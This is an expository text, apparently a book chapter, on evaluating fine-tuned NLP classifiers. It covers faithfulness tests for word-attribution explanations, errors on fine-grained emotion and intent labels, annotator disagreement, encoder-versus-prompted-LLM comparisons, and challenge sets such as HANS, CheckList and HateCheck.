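To address this, they add a masked copy of each training text, which keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with randomly deleted words. It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives results for BERT-base on SNLI, an inference dataset, in percentage points.

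| Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Parallel local search, which improves several random sets step by step, was the only method that consistently beat random search.

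The negative values mean that the standard classifier was, on average, slightly more confident when given a few selected words than when given the whole text. With enough attempts, a search can find word combinations that happen to make the classifier nearly certain, whether or not those words mattered in the original text. This became harder after retraining. Search methods that look for the best score are also bound to score well, so their success is little evidence of faithfulness unless the measure is sound.

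Retraining has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't measure. It produces a different classifier, whose explanations don't apply to one already in use. Masked copies also keep their original labels, so when "not" is masked in "not bad", the classifier is taught to call "bad" positive. It learns to guess from the remaining words, which may change what it relies on in complete texts. Developers who can't retrain can still choose how to remove words. Of the five methods that Hase and colleagues tried on standard classifiers, inserting mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed words were the least disruptive.

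### Tests with a planted answer

Deletion tests cannot check an explanation against the words a real classifier relied on, because nobody knows which words those were. Bastings and colleagues therefore created examples in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They used sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They made each dataset 20% larger by copying some of its texts, inserting artificial tokens into the copies and setting each copy's label according to those tokens. Such tokens can also be used to test the classifier rather than the explanation.

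The researchers used three types of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted just one of the two tokens into ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone would be uninformative.

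They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cues. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained without the cues scored 50%. A faithful method should therefore rank the cue tokens first. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, using the top token for single-token cues and the top two for the others. The table gives the range of precision for BERT over the three datasets.

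| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient × embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
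| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

The best method, which is also nearly the simplest, scores each word by the length of its gradient at the actual text. Other researchers had dismissed it because a length is always positive and can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Averaging the entries of the same gradient instead ruins the result because positive and negative entries cancel out. Bastings and colleagues point to another study that had used such averages and found single-token cues only 12% to 13% of the time.

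Implementation details affect the other methods as well. Integrated gradients improved on most cues when the baseline was a row of mask tokens instead of zeros, but taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped. LIME generally worked better with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token had appeared during fine-tuning. These results cast some doubt on the fidelity scores in *Robust Infidelity*. Crothers and colleagues used integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so some of their low scores may be due to poor explanations.

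The ranking doesn't hold for every architecture. On recurrent networks, gradient × embedding found every single-token cue, while gradient length scored only about 0.5 on the two-token cues. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its input back to its output.

They recommend gradient length for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines a BERT classifier's label. This is a narrower use than explaining an ordinary prediction, because the planted tokens were new to BERT's vocabulary and determined the label completely, whereas in a real review the evidence is spread over many familiar words. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the study didn't test attention or Shapley values. Gradient length gave "eastwood" its top score, so the results give the developer a reason to investigate that word, for example by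 swapping in other names.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some limits are mathematical and hold however well a method is implemented. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves such limits for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the method's scores for the first model are the sums of its scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values have both properties. LIME, attention weights and gradient length are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

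The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class. Then, for any score φ and any function g of feature j, the class contains a model f for which every complete and linear method gives feature j the score φ, and

f(x′) = g(x′ⱼ) whenever |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ δⱼ.

In words, a feature's score places no restriction on how the output responds to small changes in that feature.

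An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual input. Between these values, model A's output rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, while model B's rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at the halfway point and then falls to 0.8. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.3 in both models. But a small increase in the feature from its actual value would raise A's output and lower B's, so someone who knows only the score can only guess whether the output would rise or fall.

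This rules out the common reading that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output. It doesn't show that the scores are misleading for any particular fine-tuned BERT, because trained classifiers may be far better behaved than the models in the proof. An analyst can still measure the effect of a change directly, by using the gradient for small changes or by deleting a word and observing the output.

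*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues' result suggests. Their result assumes complex functions made of many linear pieces, but the theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* show that attribution with one score per feature already fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For example, suppose "not" alone lowers the probability by 0.20 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.40, but "not bad" raises it by 0.30. No pair of word scores can reproduce all three changes by addition. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features, which could treat "not bad" as one unit.

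### Other seeds and other domains

Two equally accurate classifiers can produce different explanations. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened with nearly equivalent models that had different initial weights. The same line of work found that a model with random parameters can produce the same attributions as a trained one, which casts doubt on the idea that attributions show what a model has learned.

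In the master's thesis *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) examined when explanations vary. He fine-tuned RoBERTa on English datasets and its French counterpart CamemBERT on French ones, repeating the training with different seeds. The seed affects the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the classification head and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off during training. He kept only classifiers whose accuracies didn't differ significantly and which gave the same labels to the texts he wanted to explain. Matching labels matter because explanations should differ when classifiers give a text different labels.

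On artificial datasets, the stability of explanations depended on the length and coherence of the text, and explanations were unstable for texts with no words typical of one label. On real French tasks (distinguishing news from opinion and judging film reviews), the difficulty of the task was unrelated to the stability of its explanations. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a retrained classifier will highlight the same words.

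Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent networks fit this pattern. The networks' attention varied most between seeds on notes from patients without diabetes, which contain little evidence for the network to use. When nothing in a text stands out, many sets of scores may be compatible with the same label.

Explanations that differ between trained copies of a classifier can still be faithful, because one copy may rely on "lovely" and another on "staff". But the explanation method may also introduce differences, for instance through the seed-dependent response to masked text that Hase and colleagues describe. Planted cues could help separate these causes, because all the copies would then rely on the same tokens and any remaining variation would come from the method. In either case, an explanation applies to one trained copy, so a developer who retrains the classifier has to produce a new one.

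There is less evidence on whether explanations stay reliable in another domain. Firmawan and Darnoto compared film reviews (231 tokens on average) with tweets (21 on average), which their classifiers labelled as hate speech or not. They report that SHAP and attention agreed less under this change of domain, but agreement could fall even if one of the two methods were perfectly stable. The datasets also differ in task, length and balance of labels, so the change in language is only one possible cause.

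The hate-speech classifiers are a weak basis for such a comparison. DeBERTa, the most accurate, scored 91.3%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 94.2%, because only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech. A cleaner experiment would use the same task, classifier and method on film reviews and on reviews of restaurants or books, with the same cue planted in both sets.

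## Errors on fine-grained labels

A fine-grained task has many labels, or labels that are close in meaning, such as 28 emotions or ratings from one to five stars. An explanation covers only one prediction, so researchers sort a classifier's mistakes by label to find out where it goes wrong.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and rare labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts: 900 express joy, 90 amusement and 10 grief. A classifier calls every grief text joy and gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 99%. An equivalent form of the F1 score uses three counts for each label k:

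F1ₖ = 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ),

where TPₖ is the number of texts that correctly receive the label, FPₖ the number that wrongly receive it, and FNₖ the number that should receive it but don't. Joy has 900 correct texts and 10 wrong ones, which gives 1,800/1,810, or 0.994. Amusement scores 1 and grief scores 0. Macro-F1, the average of the three, is about 0.66.

Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all the labels before applying the F1 formula. When every text has exactly one true label and one predicted label, it equals accuracy, which is 0.99 here.

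Macro-F1 shows the failure on grief, but it is also sensitive to chance. If the classifier had recognised one of the ten grief texts, macro-F1 would have risen by six points, to 0.73.

### GoEmotions

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, collected 58,009 English Reddit comments and had people label them with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no emotion in common. Raters could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about. They were supposed to choose neutral if they weren't certain of any, so that label covers both comments without emotion and comments the raters were unsure about.

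Before training, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. They also removed the roughly 7% of comments that then had no label left. The published scores therefore leave out the comments on which raters disagreed most.

Their classifier is BERT-base with a separate yes-or-no output for each label,

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)),

where zₖ is the classification head's score for label k. A comment gets every label whose probability passes a threshold. The macro-F1 was 0.46, and *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) gives a micro-F1 of 0.51 for the same classifier. The table lists the best and worst emotions and a few in between. Kappa measures how far two raters agree, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

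| Emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.749 |
| Amusement | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.474 |
| Love | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.555 |
| Fear | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.394 |
| Pride | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.148 |
| Nervousness | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.144 |
| Annoyance | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.192 |
| Realization | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.155 |
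| Relief | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Grief | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.095 |

BERT does best on the emotions that people recognise most consistently. Across all 27 emotions, F1 and kappa have a correlation of about 0.90, although some of this is expected because both tend to be low for rare labels. The easiest emotions also have typical words. "Thanks" is a very strong sign of gratitude and "lol" of amusement, while Demszky and colleagues found only two words that clearly marked grief, "died" and "rip".

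The classifier also predicts most labels too often. About three quarters of the comments it labels as annoyance should not have that label. However, it predicts pride, relief and grief too rarely or not at all. A different threshold would change the balance between precision and recall.

When BERT mislabels a rare emotion, it tends to choose a more common one that is similar in sentiment and intensity. For example, it confuses grief with sadness, pride with admiration, and nervousness with fear. Demszky and colleagues therefore trained two more classifiers on broader labels. Macro-F1 rose to 0.64 with six groups of emotions plus neutral, and to 0.69 with four labels (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral).

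Merging labels removes confusions within a group, but it does not make it easier to tell whether a comment expresses any emotion. Neutral is the same label in all three versions, and its F1 stayed almost constant at 0.68, 0.66 and 0.67.

Later encoders have improved only modestly on the baseline. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.55 for its own classifier and lists 0.49 for an earlier RoBERTa classifier.

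### Star ratings and customer requests

SST-5 is a set of sentences from film reviews with five labels, from very negative to very positive. Annotators rated each sentence with a slider, and the label depends on which of five equal bands their average rating falls into, on a scale from 0 to 1. If three people rate a sentence 0.50, 0.60 and 0.72, the average is 0.61 and the label is "positive". If the last person had chosen 0.68, the average would have been 0.59 and the label "neutral".

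Fine-tuned BERT models get only a little more than half of these labels right, compared with about 92% on the version of the task that has two labels and no neutral sentences. Most of the mistakes are one step away on the scale, which is what borderline ratings would produce. Accuracy and macro-F1 treat these near misses like any other mistake. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common alternative for ratings, gives a mistake between ratings i and j the weight

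wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²,

where K is the number of ratings. A mistake of two steps then counts four times as much as a mistake of one.

Intent datasets contain requests to a chatbot or customer service department, labelled by what the person wants. Banking77 has 13,083 requests to a bank and 77 intents. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that some of the intents partly overlap. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) examined the mistakes of a fine-tuned BERT-base. In three of them, the customer wanted a spare card, but the classifier predicted the intent for charges when topping up by card. The word "card" fits both intents, and the classifier seemed to associate it more strongly with the wrong one.

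CLINC150 has almost twice as many intents, but they come from ten different domains and are easier to tell apart. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 15,250 requests, about 100 per intent. The model correctly labelled 96.0% of the requests that belonged to one of the 150 intents. A large number of labels alone therefore does not explain the poor scores on GoEmotions.

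### Few examples

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counted the GoEmotions training comments that have exactly one label. There are 39 for grief, 51 for pride, 85 for nervousness and 88 for relief, compared with 12,823 for neutral. BERT's F1 ranges from 0 to 0.36 on these four emotions and is 0.68 on neutral.

Scarcity doesn't explain all the differences in F1, however. Of the four rarest labels, relief has the most comments but the second-lowest F1. Demszky and colleagues describe fear as an infrequent label and annoyance as a frequent one, yet fear has a much higher F1. They also attribute the low score on realization to rarity, but realization isn't among the four rarest labels, and low agreement between raters seems at least as likely a cause.

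It is also hard to tell whether a classifier has improved on rare labels. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and raised F1 on grief from 0 to 0.46, probably by training for longer. The test set has six grief comments, and the reported precision of 0.43 and recall of 0.50 match three correct labels out of seven predictions. The whole gain therefore comes from three comments, and it adds 1.6 points to the average F1 over 28 labels.

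Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa-base had an accuracy of 95.9% but a macro-F1 of only 63.1 on ATIS, a set of airline requests in which a single intent makes up about 71% of the test set.

### Overlapping definitions

Some GoEmotions labels have overlapping definitions. Fear is "being afraid or worried", and nervousness is "apprehension, worry, anxiety", so a comment expressing worry fits both. Annoyance is mild anger, so raters have to decide how mild the anger must be.

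In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked at how individual GoEmotions raters treated six pairs of neighbouring emotions, including anger and annoyance. Raters still differed after the researchers adjusted for some of them choosing more labels than others. A rater might often choose both labels of one pair but keep another pair apart, which suggests that the raters drew the boundaries between emotions in different places.

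The researchers found a related pattern in annotations of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one annotator chose anger for a passage, a second annotator was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. The two gave the same first label to 42% of the passages but shared at least one label on 62%.

Demszky and colleagues found evidence that the categories are not redundant. They randomly split the raters' judgments in two, looked for patterns that appeared in both halves, and found 27 statistically significant dimensions, as many as there are emotions. But a distinction that is clear across tens of thousands of comments can still be unreliable for a single comment.

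### Disagreement, wrong labels and the highest possible score

If people would label the same text differently, no classifier can match all of them. Let p(y|x) be the share of possible annotators who would give text x the label y. When each test label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the highest expected accuracy is

average over texts of max_y p(y|x).

Suppose 60% of annotators would label a comment annoyance and 40% would label it anger. A classifier does best by always predicting annoyance, which matches a single annotator's label 60% of the time. If the test label is the majority vote of three annotators, that prediction is right 65% of the time, and with five annotators it is right 68% of the time. The highest accuracy a classifier can reach therefore depends on how researchers collect the labels as well as on the texts.

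A classifier's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Two annotators would agree on this comment only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a classifier could exceed that without understanding the comment any better than they do. For the same reason, the kappa values for GoEmotions don't set a maximum F1 for each emotion. They were also measured before Demszky and colleagues dropped the labels that only one rater had chosen, and the remaining labels should be easier to predict.

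Labels can differ for reasons other than interpretation. In Öhman and colleagues' Hemingway data, one annotator labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages. Counting the blanks as judgments that no emotion was present greatly overstated this annotator's disagreement with the others. Agreement scores were about five times as high when only the 184 labelled passages were counted.

Wrong labels limit scores too. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% in the test sets of ten common datasets. A classifier that was always right would score 96.7% on such a test. A flawed classifier could score higher if the errors in the test labels followed a pattern it had learned from the training labels. This is a serious possibility when the instructions to annotators are at fault, and the paper considers faulty instructions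 the probable cause of error rates above 20%. It also reports that models scored markedly higher after the labels in the datasets it studied were corrected.

Some of Banking77's labels may also be wrong. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes published criticism of their accuracy but uses the original version of the dataset so that its results can be compared with earlier work. Small differences between high scores on Banking77 may therefore reflect how well classifiers reproduce doubtful labels.

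### Meaning that is not in the words

"Great, another update" is sincere if the writer liked the last update and sarcastic if it broke their phone. A classifier that is given only these three words has to give both comments the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. More training data of the same kind would not help, but including the earlier messages from the conversation in the input might.

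The GoEmotions raters also saw only the text of each comment, not its author or the forum it came from, so their labels are guesses. F1 on GoEmotions measures how well a classifier matches those guesses, which may differ from what the writers felt.

Other texts only imply an emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested a seven-label DistilRoBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on GoEmotions, on texts that describe an emotional situation without using emotion words. The classifier named the right emotion for 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% for texts that did contain such words. Random guessing would score 14.3%. The classifier still detected emotion in these texts, giving them an average probability of 0.44 of expressing any emotion, against 0.24 for similar neutral texts. The test texts are not Reddit comments like those in GoEmotions, so the change of source may explain part of the drop.

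Implicit abuse poses a similar problem, because a hateful post need not contain an insult or a threat. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) trained encoders on 500 posts from a dataset with six kinds of implicit hate. The best encoder scored 56.2 out of 100, compared with 60.0 for the best published method. Part of the difficulty is that annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even without a call for violence. This rule is hard to guess from the label's name, but a classifier can learn it from enough labelled posts.

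### Remedies

A common remedy for rare labels is to make mistakes on them more costly during training. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, multiplied each text's loss by

w_c = N / (K · n_c),

where N is the number of training texts, K the number of labels and n_c the number of texts with label c. If the training data had 900 texts for joy, 90 for amusement and 10 for grief, each grief text would count 90 times as much as a joy text. The researchers used these weights for all their encoders, so their results don't show how much the weights helped.

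Rodrigues and Vas's ATIS results weakly suggest that weighting helps. A simple word-count classifier with balanced weights had a macro-F1 of 68.0, five points higher than RoBERTa-base, although its accuracy was slightly lower. But the two classifiers differ in much more than the weights. Weighting makes the same few grief texts count for more but doesn't add new examples. It also raises the probabilities of rare labels, so developers have to correct for this before they treat the probabilities as confidence.

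Contrastive training is meant for labels that are close in meaning. It adds a loss that moves the vectors of texts with the same label together and pushes other vectors away:

L = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₘ)/τ) ].

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two texts with the same label, sim is their similarity, the sum runs over the other texts in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. *RuleChef* (2026) cites accuracies of 86% to 87% on Banking77 for both contrastive models and dual encoders, an older kind of sentence encoder, after training on ten examples per intent. The contrastive loss can therefore have added only a small gain over the older approach.

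Label hierarchies produce the largest gains in measured scores. Demszky and colleagues' groups of emotions raised macro-F1 by 18 points and their sentiment labels raised it by 23, but these broader labels also make the task easier. They are enough for a company that only wants to find unhappy customers, but not for a study of grief. A classifier could keep the finer labels by choosing a group first and then an emotion within it, although it would then get the emotion wrong whenever it chose the wrong group.

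Developers can also add training data. *Emo Pillars* trained encoders first on examples generated with a large language model and then on GoEmotions. Their macro-F1 was 0.28 before the GoEmotions training and 0.55 after it, so the generated examples did not replace labels from the target dataset.

Finally, training can use the distribution of the annotators' labels instead of the majority vote. If two of three raters chose annoyance and one chose anger, the targets become 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 1 and 0. Öhman and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which training on majority labels sometimes gave a higher F1, while training on the distribution gave probabilities closer to the range of human judgments. This is plausible because F1 measures only agreement with the majority label.

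Vote shares still leave out some information. If one annotator chooses both fear and anticipation and another chooses only fear, the shares are 100% for fear and 50% for anticipation. They would be the same if the second annotator had skipped anticipation and the missing answer counted as "no". *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) avoids averaging by training on individual annotators' labels. Six of its tasks come from GoEmotions.

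### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

A large language model can classify a text from a written instruction and a list of labels, without training examples for the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets with 2 to 14 fairly distinct labels. With 25,000 to 560,000 training texts, the three BERT-style models did as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and response time.

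In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment but fell behind it on topics and genres, where the labels followed specific guidelines.

The table gives results from two 2026 studies. Rodrigues and Vas compared RoBERTa-base with Claude Haiku 4.5. Piccolo and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna with two multilingual encoders, and the table shows only the one they call tabularisai. Piccolo and colleagues reduced the labels in every dataset to joy, sadness, anger and fear, so their GoEmotions results can't be compared with results for 28 labels.

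| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Measure | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 26 intents | 4,978 | Accuracy | 95.9 | 84.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 intents and "out of scope" | 15,250 | Accuracy | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| GoEmotions, English | 4 emotions | 24,802 | Macro-F1 | 77.8 | 56.3 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish tweets | 4 emotions | 2,569 | Macro-F1 | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| Universal Joy, French Facebook posts | 4 emotions | 3,800 | Macro-F1 | 58.3 | 52.9 |
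| BRIGHTER, German Reddit posts | 4 emotions | 1,388 | Macro-F1 | 71.2 | 85.4 |

RoBERTa and Claude nearly tied on CLINC150, but their accuracy differed widely by type of request. RoBERTa was right on 96.0% of the requests that belonged to an intent, compared with 89.2% for Claude. Claude recognised 85.6% of the requests that belonged to none, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa. Requests without an intent make up 18% of the test set, which leaves RoBERTa slightly ahead overall. Claude would lead if they made up more than about 20%.

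Across Piccolo and colleagues' ten datasets, the encoder averaged 71.7 and GPT-6 Luna 70.6. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive because they could not rule out a four-point advantage for the encoder. The average also matters less than the variation between datasets, since they estimate that the difference on a new dataset could plausibly exceed 20 points in either direction. The encoders tended to do better on datasets with more training data, but this pattern depends a good deal on GoEmotions, the largest dataset.

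GoEmotions may also favour the encoders because of how the researchers grouped its emotions into four labels. "Joy" includes every positive emotion, and "anger" includes disapproval. An encoder learns this grouping from the training examples, whereas a prompted model might not label calm disagreement as anger. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller prompted model, scored 58.8 on GoEmotions, slightly above GPT-6 Luna, but scored far below it on most of the other datasets.

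Šuppa and Kopčan reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tasks. They tested Jev, a decision model that takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. They gave it the label definitions from 24 published papers and compared it with the papers' own methods on 46 test sets. Jev matched or beat only 4 of the 38 methods that had learned from the paper's labelled data. They attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to an annotation rule that the label's name doesn't reveal. The evidence for this is moderate. Adding such rules to the questions raised scores by 2.5 points, but removing them from longer, optimised questions had no significant effect.

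They also tested how much 500 labelled training texts and a validation set could help on 13 of the tasks where Jev had fallen short. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained Jev and the published method each approach closed. RoBERTa-large or DeBERTaV3-large, whichever did better in validation, typically closed 59% of the gap. Jev with optimised questions closed 72%, though the two approaches were about equally accurate on most tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model many times the size of these encoders, closed 97%.

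## Hand-built test sets and repeated training runs

An ordinary test set combines many kinds of difficulty into one score. Researchers write a challenge set by hand, or generate it from templates, to test one ability. They usually take an example and change only a detail that should change its label, such as turning "The soup was good" into "The soup was not good". A sentiment classifier that ignores "not" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

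### HANS and three rules of thumb

Each example in MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labelled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI label many pairs correctly without working out who did what to whom. They built a challenge set called HANS to test whether classifiers rely on three rules of thumb. For each rule, the table gives a pair it labels correctly, a pair it labels incorrectly, and the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT-base on both kinds of pair.

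| The classifier answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Rule right | BERT (%) | Rule wrong | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95 | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99 | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4 |
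| a complete phrase or clause of the premise (constituent) | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | 98 | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16 |

The same classifier scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but averaged 55% over the six groups of HANS pairs. The separate group scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. The average alone could be mistaken for guessing, since HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", the second of which combines contradiction and neutral.

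Training on MNLI favors these rules. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle these pairs by learning to answer "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation, while still applying the overlap rule to everything else.

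HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either role, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible, as it could with "the book read the student." Difficulty alone can't explain BERT's scores, because crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%) in a sample of HANS, averaging 76% overall. Three linguists averaged 97%.

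Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a classifier that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, simple sentences would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. Adding pairs whose hypothesis contains a word that isn't in the premise would distinguish the two classifiers.

### Testing sentiment and negation

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool based on the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction one way, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the prediction more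 positive. The last two types need no labelled texts, so the researchers could run them on real tweets to airlines.

They tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on film reviews with two labels. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier failed.

| Type | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 13.2 | 2.6 |
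| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Minimum functionality | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Minimum functionality | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Minimum functionality | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Invariance | Place name replaced | 7.6 | 6.4 |
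| Invariance | Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Directional | Negative sentence added | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT usually handles "not" correctly when it is next to the word it negates, but rarely when the negation comes later or other words separate the two. This weakness isn't apparent from its accuracy on the ordinary test set of film reviews, which was 92.7% overall and 91.5% on reviews that contain a negation. Either the harder constructions are rare in the reviews, or the other words in a real review are usually enough for BERT to classify it correctly.

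Both classifiers also misclassified more than 95% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", where the right answer is "neutral". These failures are weak evidence about how the classifiers handle negation, because neither had a neutral label. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but training on two labels doesn't teach a classifier to give neutral sentences a probability in that range.

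Sentences without sentiment can still help test a classifier's associations. BERT always labelled sentences of the form "I am a black woman" negative when the group was black, gay, lesbian or atheist, and positive when it was Asian or straight. With only two labels available, every sentence had to be labelled positive or negative, but that doesn't explain why the label depended on the group.

### Testing hate-speech classifiers

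Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test cases for 29 functions, partly based on interviews with staff of organisations that monitor online hate. Eighteen functions cover kinds of hateful text, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. They fine-tuned BERT-base on two collections of tweets, of which 5% to 6% were hateful. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the functions.

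| Function | Right label | Trained on 24,783 tweets | Trained on 99,996 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 |
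| "I live with two [group]." | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| "I love [group]." | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 |
| Swearing without a target | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Overall accuracy was 63.2% and 60.2%. A program that called every case hateful would have scored 68.8%.

The results on neutral and positive statements make it harder to tell whether accuracy on "No [group] deserves to die" measures how well the classifiers understand negation. The classifier trained on fewer tweets flagged about four fifths of the sentences that only mentioned a group, so it would probably have flagged the negated sentences however it handled "no". Its 85% accuracy on "[Group] lives do not matter" may also come from flagging mentions of a group. The other classifier accepted most neutral mentions but still flagged 88% of the negated sentences, which is better evidence that it responds to hostile words and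 misses the negation.

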